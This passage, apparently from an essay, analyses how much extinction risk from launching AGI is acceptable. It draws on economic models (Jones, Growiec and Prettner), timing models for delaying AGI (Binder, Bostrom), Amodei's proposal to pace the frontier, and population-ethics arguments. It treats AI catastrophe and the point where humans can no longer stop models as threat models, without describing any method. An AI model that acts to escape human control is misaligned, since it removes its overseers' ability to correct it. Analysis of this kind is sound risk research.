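The second model doesn't have to assume a level of risk, because it calculates the highest acceptable one, but it still relies on assumptions about what AI would achieve. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to expect less growth, at least at first. An economy is like a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, so when some tasks are automated, the remaining ones still limit output. The large gains come only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these weak links. Weak links might also make the dangers arrive sooner, since someone could use an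 AI that was superhuman only at programming to attack a virology laboratory.

If AI raised growth to 4% a year instead of 10%, the cutoff would fall from 4.9% to 2.5% with γ at 2, and from 35% to about 12% with well-being close to the logarithm of consumption.

The evidence for γ is better, but it comes from choices in which people give up some consumption now for more later or for greater security. Nobody has observed a society choosing between growth and its own survival. Growiec and Prettner warn that people's willingness to even out their spending over time may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

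No such planner exists either. The decision may rest with a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, and Growiec and Prettner think these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that competition can push even worried developers to hurry, and that those who most fear a rival's weak safeguards have the strongest reason to launch first. A planner would count the ruin of both sides in a race, and so would require a larger benefit before launching than a single developer would.

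### Paying to reduce the risk

All these cutoffs treat the launch risk as fixed. If money can lower it, a planner who finds the risk acceptable may still do better by spending on safety before launching. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop AI and works out how much to spend on reducing the risk.

He again starts with the value of life. If an American life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people.

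The best amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the main example, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years, half of that risk cannot be removed, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If the planner also cares about one future generation the size of the present one, the best share rises to 29.5%.

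Jones ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, mostly where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. The ranges for effectiveness are his own assumptions, so these proportions aren't probabilities that the spending would work. In his August 2025 slides, Jones considers it straightforward to justify spending far less, a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion.

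Growiec and Prettner ask instead how much people would pay if money could remove the danger completely. With logarithmic well-being, 3% discounting and 30% growth, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Under the same assumptions, the planner would accept a risk of up to 45% rather than do without AI. These answers are consistent because the planner expects AI to make people so rich that the remaining eighth of their consumption would soon be far more than they have now. A planner who would accept a very large risk to have AI can therefore still have good reason to invest in its safety.

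## Timing models that weigh safer AGI against the risks of waiting

More time, like more money, may lower the risk of launching AGI, since researchers can keep studying how to control it before anyone launches it. Binder (2021) models which launch date gives humanity the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

### When to stop waiting

The model needs three numbers: today's launch risk p₀, the background risk h, and safety progress r, which is the proportional yearly fall in launch risk. (Jones's r was a discount rate and has nothing to do with this one.) After t years of waiting,

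- the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−ht)
- the launch risk is p₀ × e^(−rt)
- the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀ × e^(−rt))

Suppose the launch risk has fallen to p. One more year of research lowers it by r × p. The same year costs h × (1 − p), because dying out during the wait only makes a difference if the launch would have succeeded. People should keep waiting while the gain is larger than the cost, and launch when the two are equal:

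r × p = h × (1 − p), or p = h/(r + h)

In Binder's example, launch risk falls by 10% a year and background risk is 0.1% a year, so the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. The launch risk in the table starts at 20%.

| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving the wait | Launch risk | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 99% | 7.4% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 98% | 2.7% | 95.4% |
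| 30 | 97% | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 0.1% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | Almost zero | 90.5% |

The best wait is about 30 years, though even waiting a century is better than launching immediately. Launching 20 years too early loses more than four percentage points, compared with about one for launching 20 years too late, so uncertainty about the right date favours a later launch.

Today's launch risk affects only how long people must wait to reach the threshold, not the threshold itself. The threshold depends heavily on safety progress. If launch risk fell by only 1% a year, people should launch once it reaches about 9%, after a wait of almost 80 years. The formula should also include the loss from delay, λ, alongside h, but at roughly one part in a billion λ is far too small to matter.

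Binder assumes that everyone who tries to build superintelligence succeeds. He thinks this barely weakens the argument, because a cheap failed attempt changes nothing. He also treats all successful launches as equally good, so the model can't account for delays that make success better or worse.

### Launches by people who fear for themselves

Binder points out that most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants and ideals, than about humanity's. They face a higher yearly risk than humanity does, so they should accept a more dangerous launch. With the same safety progress, a government that puts its own chance of destruction in a nuclear war at 1% a year would have a threshold of 0.01/0.11, or 9%, about nine times humanity's.

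If h is instead the chance that an individual dies this year, it is about 2.5% for an average person with 40 years left, and the threshold rises to 0.025/0.125, or 20%. Someone who counted only people now alive would therefore launch immediately at a risk of 20%. Humanity would then have an 80% chance of survival, but waiting 30 years could have raised that to 96%.

Binder concludes that publishing safety research could do harm by prompting an earlier launch. Suppose a new technique cuts the launch risk from 12% to 8%. The threatened government would accept a risk of 8%, but that is still far too high for humanity, so the technique could lead to a launch that nobody would otherwise have made yet. If the government would have launched anyway three years later, when the risk had fallen to 9%, the technique has made the launch slightly safer. It does harm only if something, such as a treaty,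 would have stopped the government in the meantime.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom works out the launch date that would be best for existing people. He uses the 2.5% death rate before AGI, which he calls m₀, and a rate of 1/1,400, or about 0.07%, after a successful launch, which he calls m₁. Adding up everyone's expected years of life gives a threshold of

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

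If each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk, people who can wait should launch only once the risk has fallen to 19%. This is far below the 97% that he finds acceptable when the only alternative is never to launch. On this formula, people facing a 97% risk should wait about 16 years.

The next table starts from a launch risk of 50%. The middle column uses Bostrom's formula, and the last uses Binder's with h at 0.1% a year.

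| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait, counting only the lifespans of people now alive | Best wait, counting humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3 years |

Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is fast, the safety work is soon finished, and if it is slow, people die of old age before AGI becomes much safer. The argument from slow progress holds only for people now alive. For humanity as a whole, slow progress favours a very long wait, because the background risk each year is so small. If safety work cuts the risk from AGI by 1% a year, waiting 170 years raises the chance of success from 50% to about 77%.

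The two moral views roughly agree on a short delay when safety research works well, but disagree completely when it barely works. Binder's formula provides a crude version of the impersonal analysis that Bostrom did not do, and it gives longer waits in every row.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then lets people care less about years that are further off. This can move the best launch date in either direction. Here are the launch thresholds when safety research removes 10% of the risk each year:

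| | No discounting | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Life after AGI is as good as now | 19% | 15% |
| Life after AGI is twice as good | 19% | 25% |

If AGI only makes lives longer, most of its benefits come in later centuries. Impatient people give those centuries little weight and don't want to risk the decades they already expect to live, so they wait for a safer launch. If AGI also makes each year twice as good, impatient people want the improvement soon and will accept a higher risk to get it. Making life after AGI thousands of times better adds little to the risk people will accept. Without discounting, the risk threshold for launching never rises above m₀/(m₀ + r), about 19%, however good that life is, because a better outcome also gives people more reason to make sure they get it.

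People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He models this caution with a curve fitted to health economists' estimates. With 3% discounting and life twice as good after AGI, adding the curve lengthens the best wait from about 7 years to about 8.5 if launching today carries a 50% risk. If the risk is 20%, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting about a year.

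A total utilitarian can't make either adjustment, because every year of well-being counts the same.

The best launch date also varies by person. Under the formula without discounting, someone with ten years left to live should accept a launch risk of about 48%, while someone with sixty years left should accept only about 13%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would make the best date earlier, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

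### A short pause once AGI exists

Safety research will probably speed up once AGI exists, then slow down. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid progress for the first few weeks or months after AGI is built, fast progress for about a year, slower progress for several years, and then hardly any for a long time.

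This leads to his practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it fully. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, hurrying towards AGI is worthwhile because it brings the productive period sooner. In one result, the launch comes 1.3 years from now, although AGI would otherwise have taken five years to arrive.

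A hypothetical example shows how much of this advice depends on counting only people alive today. Suppose early work on the finished system cuts the launch risk from 20% to 8%, and further research then reduces the remaining risk by 5% a year. Another year of research would lower the launch risk by 0.4 percentage points. Over that year, deaths from ordinary causes would reduce existing people's chance of living to benefit by 2.3 points, so someone counting only them should launch. A background extinction risk of 0.1% a year would reduce humanity's chance of survival by only 0.09 points, so a total utilitarian should continue the research for about 28 more years, until the launch risk reached 2%.

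The argument for pausing late rather than early also applies to a total utilitarian, who likewise wants research time when it is most productive. The argument for hurrying before the pause is much weaker for a total utilitarian, because delaying AGI by a year loses so little value.

Testing gives another reason to pause. In one of Bostrom's models, the launch risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. A single test at the start would lower the expected risk to about 20% if the system passed, or raise it to about 80% if it failed. The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed launch date. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge would actually hold back a system that failed.

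Conditions outside the laboratory could also change how long a pause is best. Systems just short of AGI might spread bioweapons or raise the chance of war, which would make waiting more dangerous. But if doctors were about to cut age-related decline by 90% without AGI, Bostrom says existing people might do best to wait 50 years, since no more of them would die in that time than now die in ten years.

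### Objections to counting only the living

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects more to the premises of Bostrom's paper than to its mathematics. He is alarmed that it recommends an immediate launch in some cases even with a 95% chance that everyone dies. On the threshold formula without discounting, this happens only if waiting barely helps, with safety research removing less than about 0.06% of the risk each year. His main objection, which applies at any level of risk, is that Bostrom considers only people alive today, and mostly their well-being rather than what they want. The calculation therefore leaves out Häggström's own concern for future generations.

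He suspects that most people wouldn't accept a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss. He calls the sentence that restricts the paper to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the recommendations while readers act on them.

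Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In replies to readers of the forum version, he said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible mixture of views, so its implications are worth knowing. He added that governments already behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about all possible future people. He thinks people's concern for their children favours a later launch and concern for their parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. That reply covers only relatives who are already alive, and none of these replies addresses consent.

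The arithmetic also favours an imagined deal in which 97% of people die at once and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years each, which is more than the 40 years that people expect now. Bostrom can't easily treat this as a different case from a 97% chance of killing everyone, since he says that p can stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. Under his curve for diminishing value, the deal would no longer be worth taking, but without discounting, one that killed 92% still would be. His reply that this is only one part of a larger moral view is more convincing here, because the other parts could rule out the deal.

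The deal is horrible, but a total utilitarian would consider it far better than the gamble, because about 240 million survivors could rebuild the population.

Another reader of the forum version asked why the main analysis treats AGI as the only route to very long lives, when biotechnology might provide them within a few decades. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the optimal delay, but said that progress had been slow so far. If medicine did make very long lives possible before AGI, most of the reason to hurry in his calculation would disappear.

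### Whether AGI makes later centuries safer

Binder's threshold assumes that a successful launch ends the danger. To relax this, put extinction risk into Bostrom's formula in place of individual deaths. If h₁ is the yearly extinction risk after a successful launch, and a year of life afterwards is no better than one before, humanity should launch at

p = (h − h₁)/(h + r)

With h at 0.1% and r at 10%, the threshold is about 1% if AGI removes all later risk and 0.5% if it removes half. If AGI removes none, the threshold is zero, and humanity should never launch.

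The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* contains a century-by-century version of the earlier calculation for constant background risk. If every century has the same value v and the same risk R of extinction, the expected value of the future is

v × (1 − R)/R

A risk of 20% a century makes the future worth four centuries of human life, and a risk of 1% makes it worth 99. If AGI cut the risk from 20% to 1%, p* would be 1 − 4/99, or 96%. If AGI cut the risk only to 10%, the future would be worth nine centuries and p* would be 56%.

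The 20% is probably too high for this purpose. Thorstad uses it as a round figure for the estimates of pessimists such as Ord, who puts existential risk over the next century at one in six. Ord's total includes his one in ten for unaligned AI, which should be counted in p instead. Removing it leaves about 7%, which makes p* 87%.

Background risk may also fall without AGI. Pessimists often say that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a few dangerous centuries followed by lasting safety if it survives. The table uses Thorstad's formula for this scenario to calculate p* if AGI would immediately reduce the risk to 1%.

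| Centuries at 20% risk without AGI, before risk falls to 1% | Value without AGI, in centuries | p* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 35% |
| 5 | 35 | 65% |
| 10 | 14 | 86% |
| Forever | 4 | 96% |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Pessimists themselves are alarmed because new technology brings new ways to destroy ourselves, and future technology will be even more powerful. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they give too little detail. He argues that even uniting all countries would give a large nation at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction, since several nations already contain at least 5% of the world's people. The long, safe future that pessimists hope for would need a much bigger change.

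Thorstad's doubts affect both sides of the comparison. If risk stays high without AGI, V0 is small and building looks better, but if risk also stays high with AGI, V1 is small too and building gains little. He deliberately leaves aside the suggestion that AI itself might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage the risks. A utilitarian needs this to be true to get a p* of 96%, and the model includes no evidence for it.

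### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise reason to expect safety in a 2020 model where risk rises with consumption and falls with work on safety. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption, as in Jones's models, so they move workers into safety work. Risk first rises and then falls towards zero, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

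Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a safer future but has several doubts. Technology, not consumption, drives the dangers that worry pessimists most, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, but in practice each country would like the others to pay.

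If the curve exists, moving along it faster might be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up technology in general shortens each dangerous stage and brings forward the rich, cautious society that follows. A stage with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction has a 9.5% chance of killing everyone if it lasts 100 years, but a 4.9% chance if it lasts 50. A later version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may well be high.

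That argument concerns state risks, whereas launching AGI is a transition risk, which hurrying doesn't reduce. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the argument that bringing forward a dangerous experiment leaves its total risk unchanged, and that faster growth increases the risk if doing experiments more quickly makes them disproportionately dangerous. For example, if doubling the pace quadrupled the yearly risk, the total risk would double even though it was spread over half as many years.

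The effect of faster growth depends on whether safety research speeds up too, as Ord's analysis of uneven progress suggested. If growth brought forward both AGI and the research on controlling it by ten years, humanity would face the same launch risk but avoid ten years of background risk. With h, the annual background risk, at 0.1%, that is a gain of about one percentage point. If only AGI arrived earlier, the launch risk in Binder's example could be 20% instead of 7.4%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claim is about a speed-up across all sectors, and they accept that acceleration can increase risk when policy fails badly enough.

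The forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the argument for speeding past the peak of existential risk may break down if the peak is high enough, as it might be with AGI. It suggests that people worried about extinction should instead put a larger share of resources into safety at the same rate of growth, which would lower the risk curve.

### The request for an extra year or two

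In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei asked for a far shorter delay than the 30 years in Binder's example. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies racing to build AGI. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly controlled agents would do. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

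The table shows the loss from a two-year delay, assuming an initial launch risk of 10%. The first three values of h come from the forecasts of extinction and catastrophe discussed earlier.

| Yearly risk | Source of the figure | Chance of dying during the delay | Delay is worthwhile if launch risk falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008% | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.016% | 9.99% |
| 0.04% | Specialists, 2022 | 0.08% | 9.93% |
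| 0.07% | Upper limit from the 2026 panel | 0.14% | 9.87% |
| 0.1% | Binder's example | 0.2% | 9.82% |
| 2.5% | An average person's risk of death | 4.9% | 5.3% |

Even at Binder's h, a total utilitarian would accept a two-year delay for research that removed less than 1% of the launch risk each year. Someone who counts only people now alive would need the research to remove about 27% each year. Removing 10% a year would lower the risk from 10% to 8.1%, which is easily enough to justify the delay on the total utilitarian view but far too little if only existing people count.

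At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million existing people would die during the two-year delay, and each might otherwise have lived another 1,400 years. A total utilitarian has to count those 170 billion lost years of life. But Newberry estimated that 100 trillion people might live in future even if humanity stayed on Earth. On that estimate, cutting extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 10 trillion years of life, some 60 times as many as the delay would lose.

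Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He says today's models provide plenty of useful evidence. His view resembles Bostrom's case for a late pause, although Amodei wants the extra time before AI reaches its most dangerous abilities and Bostrom mainly wants it afterwards.

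The calculation that supports waiting two years also supports waiting longer. At a launch risk of 8.1%, another year of work that cut the risk by a tenth would lower it by about 0.8 percentage points, while humanity would lose 0.09 points by waiting. Under Binder's rule, people would wait 23 years if the risk started at 10%. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, likewise argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. America's lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks researchers need, so he wants the two countries to agree on a slowdown.

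The threshold formula can also include rivals. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a careless rival launches first, with a 20% risk of killing everyone. With h at 0.1% and r at 10%, the careful developer should then launch when its own risk has fallen to about 7%, instead of waiting for 1%. Another year of research at that point would cut the risk by 0.7 percentage points, but the chance of being overtaken by a worse launch would add almost as much. An enforceable agreement that removed the rival would make it worth waiting until the risk had fallen to 1%.

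Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move into secret or military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous leap when it ended. Pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. In the model, these problems would slow safety progress or even reverse it, in which case waiting would serve no purpose.

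Amodei has so far committed to much less than the year or two he asked for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's follow-up essay of 30 November. In it, Amodei promises that for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models remain before humans can no longer stop them, so the promise would gain 84 days. At 10% safety progress a year, that would reduce a launch risk of 10% to about 9.8%. Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't adopt alone. Over six generations, it would gain 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower half of the range he asked for.

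## Moral arguments about whether people who may never exist count

The best waiting times in these models differ widely, mainly because Binder counts humanity's whole future and Bostrom counts only people alive today. Choosing between these approaches is a problem in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. Total utilitarianism is one theory in population ethics, and some of the others reverse the verdict on AGI.

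### One gamble under five theories

Suppose that Earth has room for eight billion people at a time and that humanity will last about another 10,000 years unless AGI kills everyone. Each year of life counts as one unit of well-being. Without AGI, people live for 80 years. If AGI is launched successfully, everyone lives for 800 years, including people alive today, but Earth still has room for only eight billion at a time, so only a tenth as many people ever live. The launch has a 10% chance of failing, in which case everyone dies, at an average age of 40.

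| Outcome | People alive now or later | Good years in each life |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 1,000 billion | 80 |
| AGI succeeds | 100 billion | 800 |
| AGI causes extinction | 8 billion | 40 |

A total utilitarian multiplies the number of people by the good years each of them lives. If AGI is never built, 1,000 billion people live 80 good years each. If it is launched successfully, 100 billion people live 800 each. Both total 80,000 billion good years, so a total utilitarian would accept no launch risk, because success adds nothing to the total.

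The other four theories all favour building:

- **Average utilitarianism** ranks outcomes by well-being per person. Building is worth 0.9 × 800 + 0.1 × 40, or 724, and never building is worth 80.
- **Critical-level utilitarianism** subtracts a fixed amount from each life before adding them up. If the level is 20, never building is worth 1,000 × 60, or 60,000. Building is worth 0.9 × 100 × 780 + 0.1 × 8 × 20, or 70,216.
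- **A person-affecting view** counts only the eight billion people alive now. They get 724 years each if people build and 80 if they don't. (These match the averages because everyone in a given outcome lives equally long.)
- **A variable-value view** gives each extra person less weight than the last. One version multiplies average well-being by N/(N + 100), where N is the population in billions. Building is then worth about 360 and never building about 73.

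Suppose instead that AGI leaves lifespans at 80 years but opens enough room in space for ten times as many people, 10,000 billion in all. The table gives the break-even risk p* and the verdict at a 10% launch risk for both versions.

| Theory | AGI makes lives ten times longer | AGI makes humanity ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Never build (p* of 0%) | Build (90%) |
| Average | Build (95%) | Never build (0%) |
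| Critical-level, set at 20 | Build (23%) | Build (90%) |
| Person-affecting | Build (95%) | Never build (0%) |
| Variable-value | Build (82%) | Never build (8.5%) |

Four of the five verdicts reverse. Decker expects people who care about how many people exist to favour AGI, and in the last column they do. But if AGI mainly lengthens lives in a world that is already full, total utilitarians are the only group in the table who should refuse the gamble. The critical-level verdict in the middle column changes to never building if the level is set below about 9 good years.

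The average view and the person-affecting view can disagree about whether to delay AGI. Suppose AGI would lengthen lives and ten years of research would cut the launch risk from 10% to 3.7%. About 22% of people now alive would die during those ten years, so waiting would reduce a living person's expected lifespan from 724 years to about 620. But it would raise the average over everyone who ever lives to about 760 years, because most people are born later and benefit from the safer launch. Of the five theories, only the person-affecting view favours building now over waiting.

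### Parfit's two wars

The best-known argument for counting future people comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and Earth could stay habitable for another billion years.

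In the example without AGI, if a war killed 99% of eight billion people, they would lose about 317 billion years of life. Killing the last 80 million would take only another 3 billion years from people already alive, but it would also prevent 992 billion later lives, totalling about 79,000 billion years. If survivors of the war that killed 99% could soon rebuild the population, the last 1% of deaths would do about 250 times as much harm as the first 99%. On a person-affecting view, which doesn't count the later lives that were prevented, the last 1% would do about a hundredth as much harm as the first 99%.

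Mogensen begins his paper with the same fact as Decker, that billions of people will die even if humanity survives. Decker concludes that extinction is nothing special, but Mogensen observes that people who die ordinarily are survived by others, and asks why that matters so much. One answer is the number of good lives still to come. Another is that humanity is itself worth preserving, as a great work of art might be, and this answer doesn't involve adding up well-being.

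Another answer relies only on what living people want. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, models people who face both their own death and human extinction. Unless they are purely selfish, having children can partly make up for the risk of their own death, but not for the risk of extinction. A parent who would give up years of life for her children has good reason to think that everyone dying at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

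### If any change alters who is born

Decker concedes that the people who would live in a world without AGI would refuse the gamble. He disregards their refusal because any change to the world alters who is born.

Different choices bring different people into existence. A choice can therefore leave later people worse off than others would have been in their place, without harming any particular person. Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and he concluded that the worse outcome still counts against the choice.

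Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes the point with climate change in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, a dialogue between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of himself. The utilitarian supposes that the worst effects of warming are about 80 years away. By then, a world that limits warming will contain completely different people from a world that doesn't, so there is no fixed group whom the policy helps. If we can ignore anyone whose existence depends on our choice, we can also ignore nearly all the victims of warming.

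Few people would accept that, and they don't need to. An engineer who designs a dam to last 150 years doesn't know who will live below it in 2170, but can be confident that they won't want it to burst. We can likewise ask what the people of the next century would want without knowing who they will be. Decker overlooks the option of considering whoever will exist, and moves straight from particular future people to "all the myriads who could have been".

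His argument from identity therefore fails, but his conclusion might still be right. A burst dam harms the people who live there, whoever they are, but if humanity dies out, there is nobody in the next century to be worse off. Someone could care a great deal about how well off future people are without caring whether there are any. The non-utilitarian Karnofsky, for example, thinks it is good to have better-off people instead of worse-off ones, but neutral to have more people, as long as their lives are reasonably good.

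Excluding future people also rules out one of Decker's own arguments. A commenter on his post pointed out that if only the living count, the people who would settle the galaxy with AGI's help matter as little as the people whom extinction would prevent from existing. Bringing forward the deaths of those now alive then becomes "a really big deal".

### Whether adding happy people is neutral

Without the argument from identity, Decker needs the claim that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. Many people find this intuitive, but it is surprisingly difficult to maintain. Karnofsky's utilitarian asks his opponent to compare three worlds, with well-being on a scale of ten:

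- World A has 5 billion people at 8.
- World B has 5 billion people at 8.1 and another 5 billion at 7.
- World C has 10 billion people at 8.

World B seems better than A, since the first group is slightly better off and the second is a neutral addition. C seems better than B, since half the people lose 0.1 points and the other half gain 1. C is therefore better than A. But C is A with 5 billion more people, so adding them was an improvement rather than neutral.

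Mogensen presents a simpler version by the philosopher John Broome. Afryea has a well-being of 5, and we could add a second person, Beom-seok, with a well-being of either 5 or 6. If adding him at either level is neutral, and a neutral addition leaves the world exactly as good as before, then both additions are as good as not adding him, so they are equally good. But adding him at 6 is better for him than adding him at 5, and worse for nobody.

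Defenders of neutrality can reply that a world with an extra happy person is neither better than the original, nor worse, nor exactly as good. That blocks Broome's argument, but it makes neutrality "greedy", in his word, because a neutral addition can now cancel a real gain or loss. Consider three outcomes:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Never exists |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

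Outcome 3 is not better than 1, because it only adds a happy person. Outcome 3 is better than 2, because the same two people have more well-being in total and share it equally. So 2 can't be better than 1, because then 3 would be too. But 2 should be better than 1, because Afryea gains a point and the only other change is supposed to be neutral.

Mogensen uses this result to show that greedy neutrality could cancel whatever else makes human survival worthwhile. It could also cancel the benefits of AGI. In this case, the people now alive take Afryea's place, and the people born after a successful launch take Beom-seok's. The first group gains and adding the second is neutral, yet the outcome as a whole may be no better than before. Someone who defends AGI by appealing to neutrality therefore can't just add up the gains to people now alive, and may have to accept that neither building AGI nor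 refusing to build it is better.

Another difficulty is that hardly anyone thinks adding miserable people is neutral. Karnofsky's utilitarian imagines that humanity has a 99% chance of a huge flourishing civilisation and a 1% chance of an equally huge dystopia. He argues that if the good lives count for nothing and the bad ones count against survival, we should hope for extinction. Mogensen rejects this kind of argument because it assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall. Anyone who accepts greedy neutrality must already deny that assumption.

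The utilitarian can make a better argument from the same example. Someone who prefers survival at those odds seems to value the flourishing civilisation at least about 1% as much as they fear the dystopia. He assumes a population of 10^18, and 1% of that is 10^16 lives, more than a million times the number alive today. This is a strong reason to give future people some weight, although someone might prefer survival for other reasons, such as wanting humanity's projects to continue.

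### The price of counting everyone

A total utilitarian avoids these puzzles by counting every happy life as an improvement, but must then accept what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This is the claim that for any population with excellent lives, there is a better one in which a much larger number of people have lives barely worth living. In the example, 1,000 billion people with 80 good years each have 80,000 billion good years in total. A population of 100,000 billion people who each get the equivalent of one good year has a higher total.

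Karnofsky's non-utilitarian raises an even worse case. He compares 10^18 flourishing people with 10^18 people in terrible suffering plus some vast number of people whose lives are mediocre but worth living. If that number is large enough, the total view favours the second world. The utilitarian accepts this, partly because the total view is simple and partly because people may be unable to imagine numbers so large. He adds that philosophers have proved theorems strongly suggesting that no theory can satisfy all our intuitions about population. The non-utilitarian replies that he feels he has been "tricked/talked into seeing no alternative", a common reaction to population ethics.

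AGI could make these comparisons matter in practice, because launching it could be a success on one theory and a disaster on the other. Mogensen discusses a future described by the economist Robin Hanson, in which software copies of human minds do most of the work and many run for only minutes or hours. Suppose that 100 billion copies each have one pleasant hour. If they are conscious, a total utilitarian adds about 11 million good years. With the critical level at 20, each copy instead counts as a loss of almost 20 years, or about 2,000 billion years altogether.

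Philosophers often adopt a critical level to escape the repugnant conclusion. It also favours long lives, because one life worth 10 is better than two worth 5. This is why the critical-level view supported AGI that lengthened lives in the example. But it is hard to believe that a happy life can make the world worse just by being short. Mogensen adds that most wild animals probably fall below any level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, so on this view the world would be better without nearly all of them.

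One can also keep the total view and reject the assumption that a single number measures well-being. In what Mogensen calls lexical total utilitarianism, each life has one score for higher goods, such as art and understanding, and another for lower pleasures. Lower pleasures affect a comparison only when the totals for higher goods are equal. No number of dull but pleasant lives can then outweigh one good life.

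Under this rule, even a launch risk of one in a billion would be too high if AGI brought only comfort and left the total of higher goods unchanged. If AGI increased the higher goods at all, the ordinary calculation of p* would apply to those goods alone. Mogensen describes a softer version, in which a large gain in lower goods can outweigh a small enough loss of higher ones.

Average utilitarianism also avoids the repugnant conclusion, but Parfit found a case that is at least as bad for it. If most people are in torment, adding children who will suffer slightly less raises the average, so on this view it improves the world. Mogensen and his colleagues found that non-philosophers often agreed when they compared concrete populations, but tended to think adding such lives was bad when they considered it in the abstract.

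A more practical problem for average utilitarians is whom to include in the average. The example included only people alive now or later, but the theory gives no reason to leave out people who have already died, or animals. Mogensen reports a result by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas that when a very large population exists whatever we choose, average utilitarianism behaves like critical-level utilitarianism, with the critical level set at that population's average well-being. Most creatures that have ever lived were wild animals. If their average well-being was close to zero, so is the critical level, and an average utilitarian should reach the same verdicts as a total utilitarian. This would reverse both average utilitarian verdicts in the earlier table.

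Karnofsky sympathises with both sides of his dialogue. He expects these arguments would lead him to spend a substantial part of $1 billion on reducing existential risk, but probably not most of it. He thinks the risks from advanced AI deserve attention even without counting potential people, because they are so large and neglected.

### What risk living people would accept

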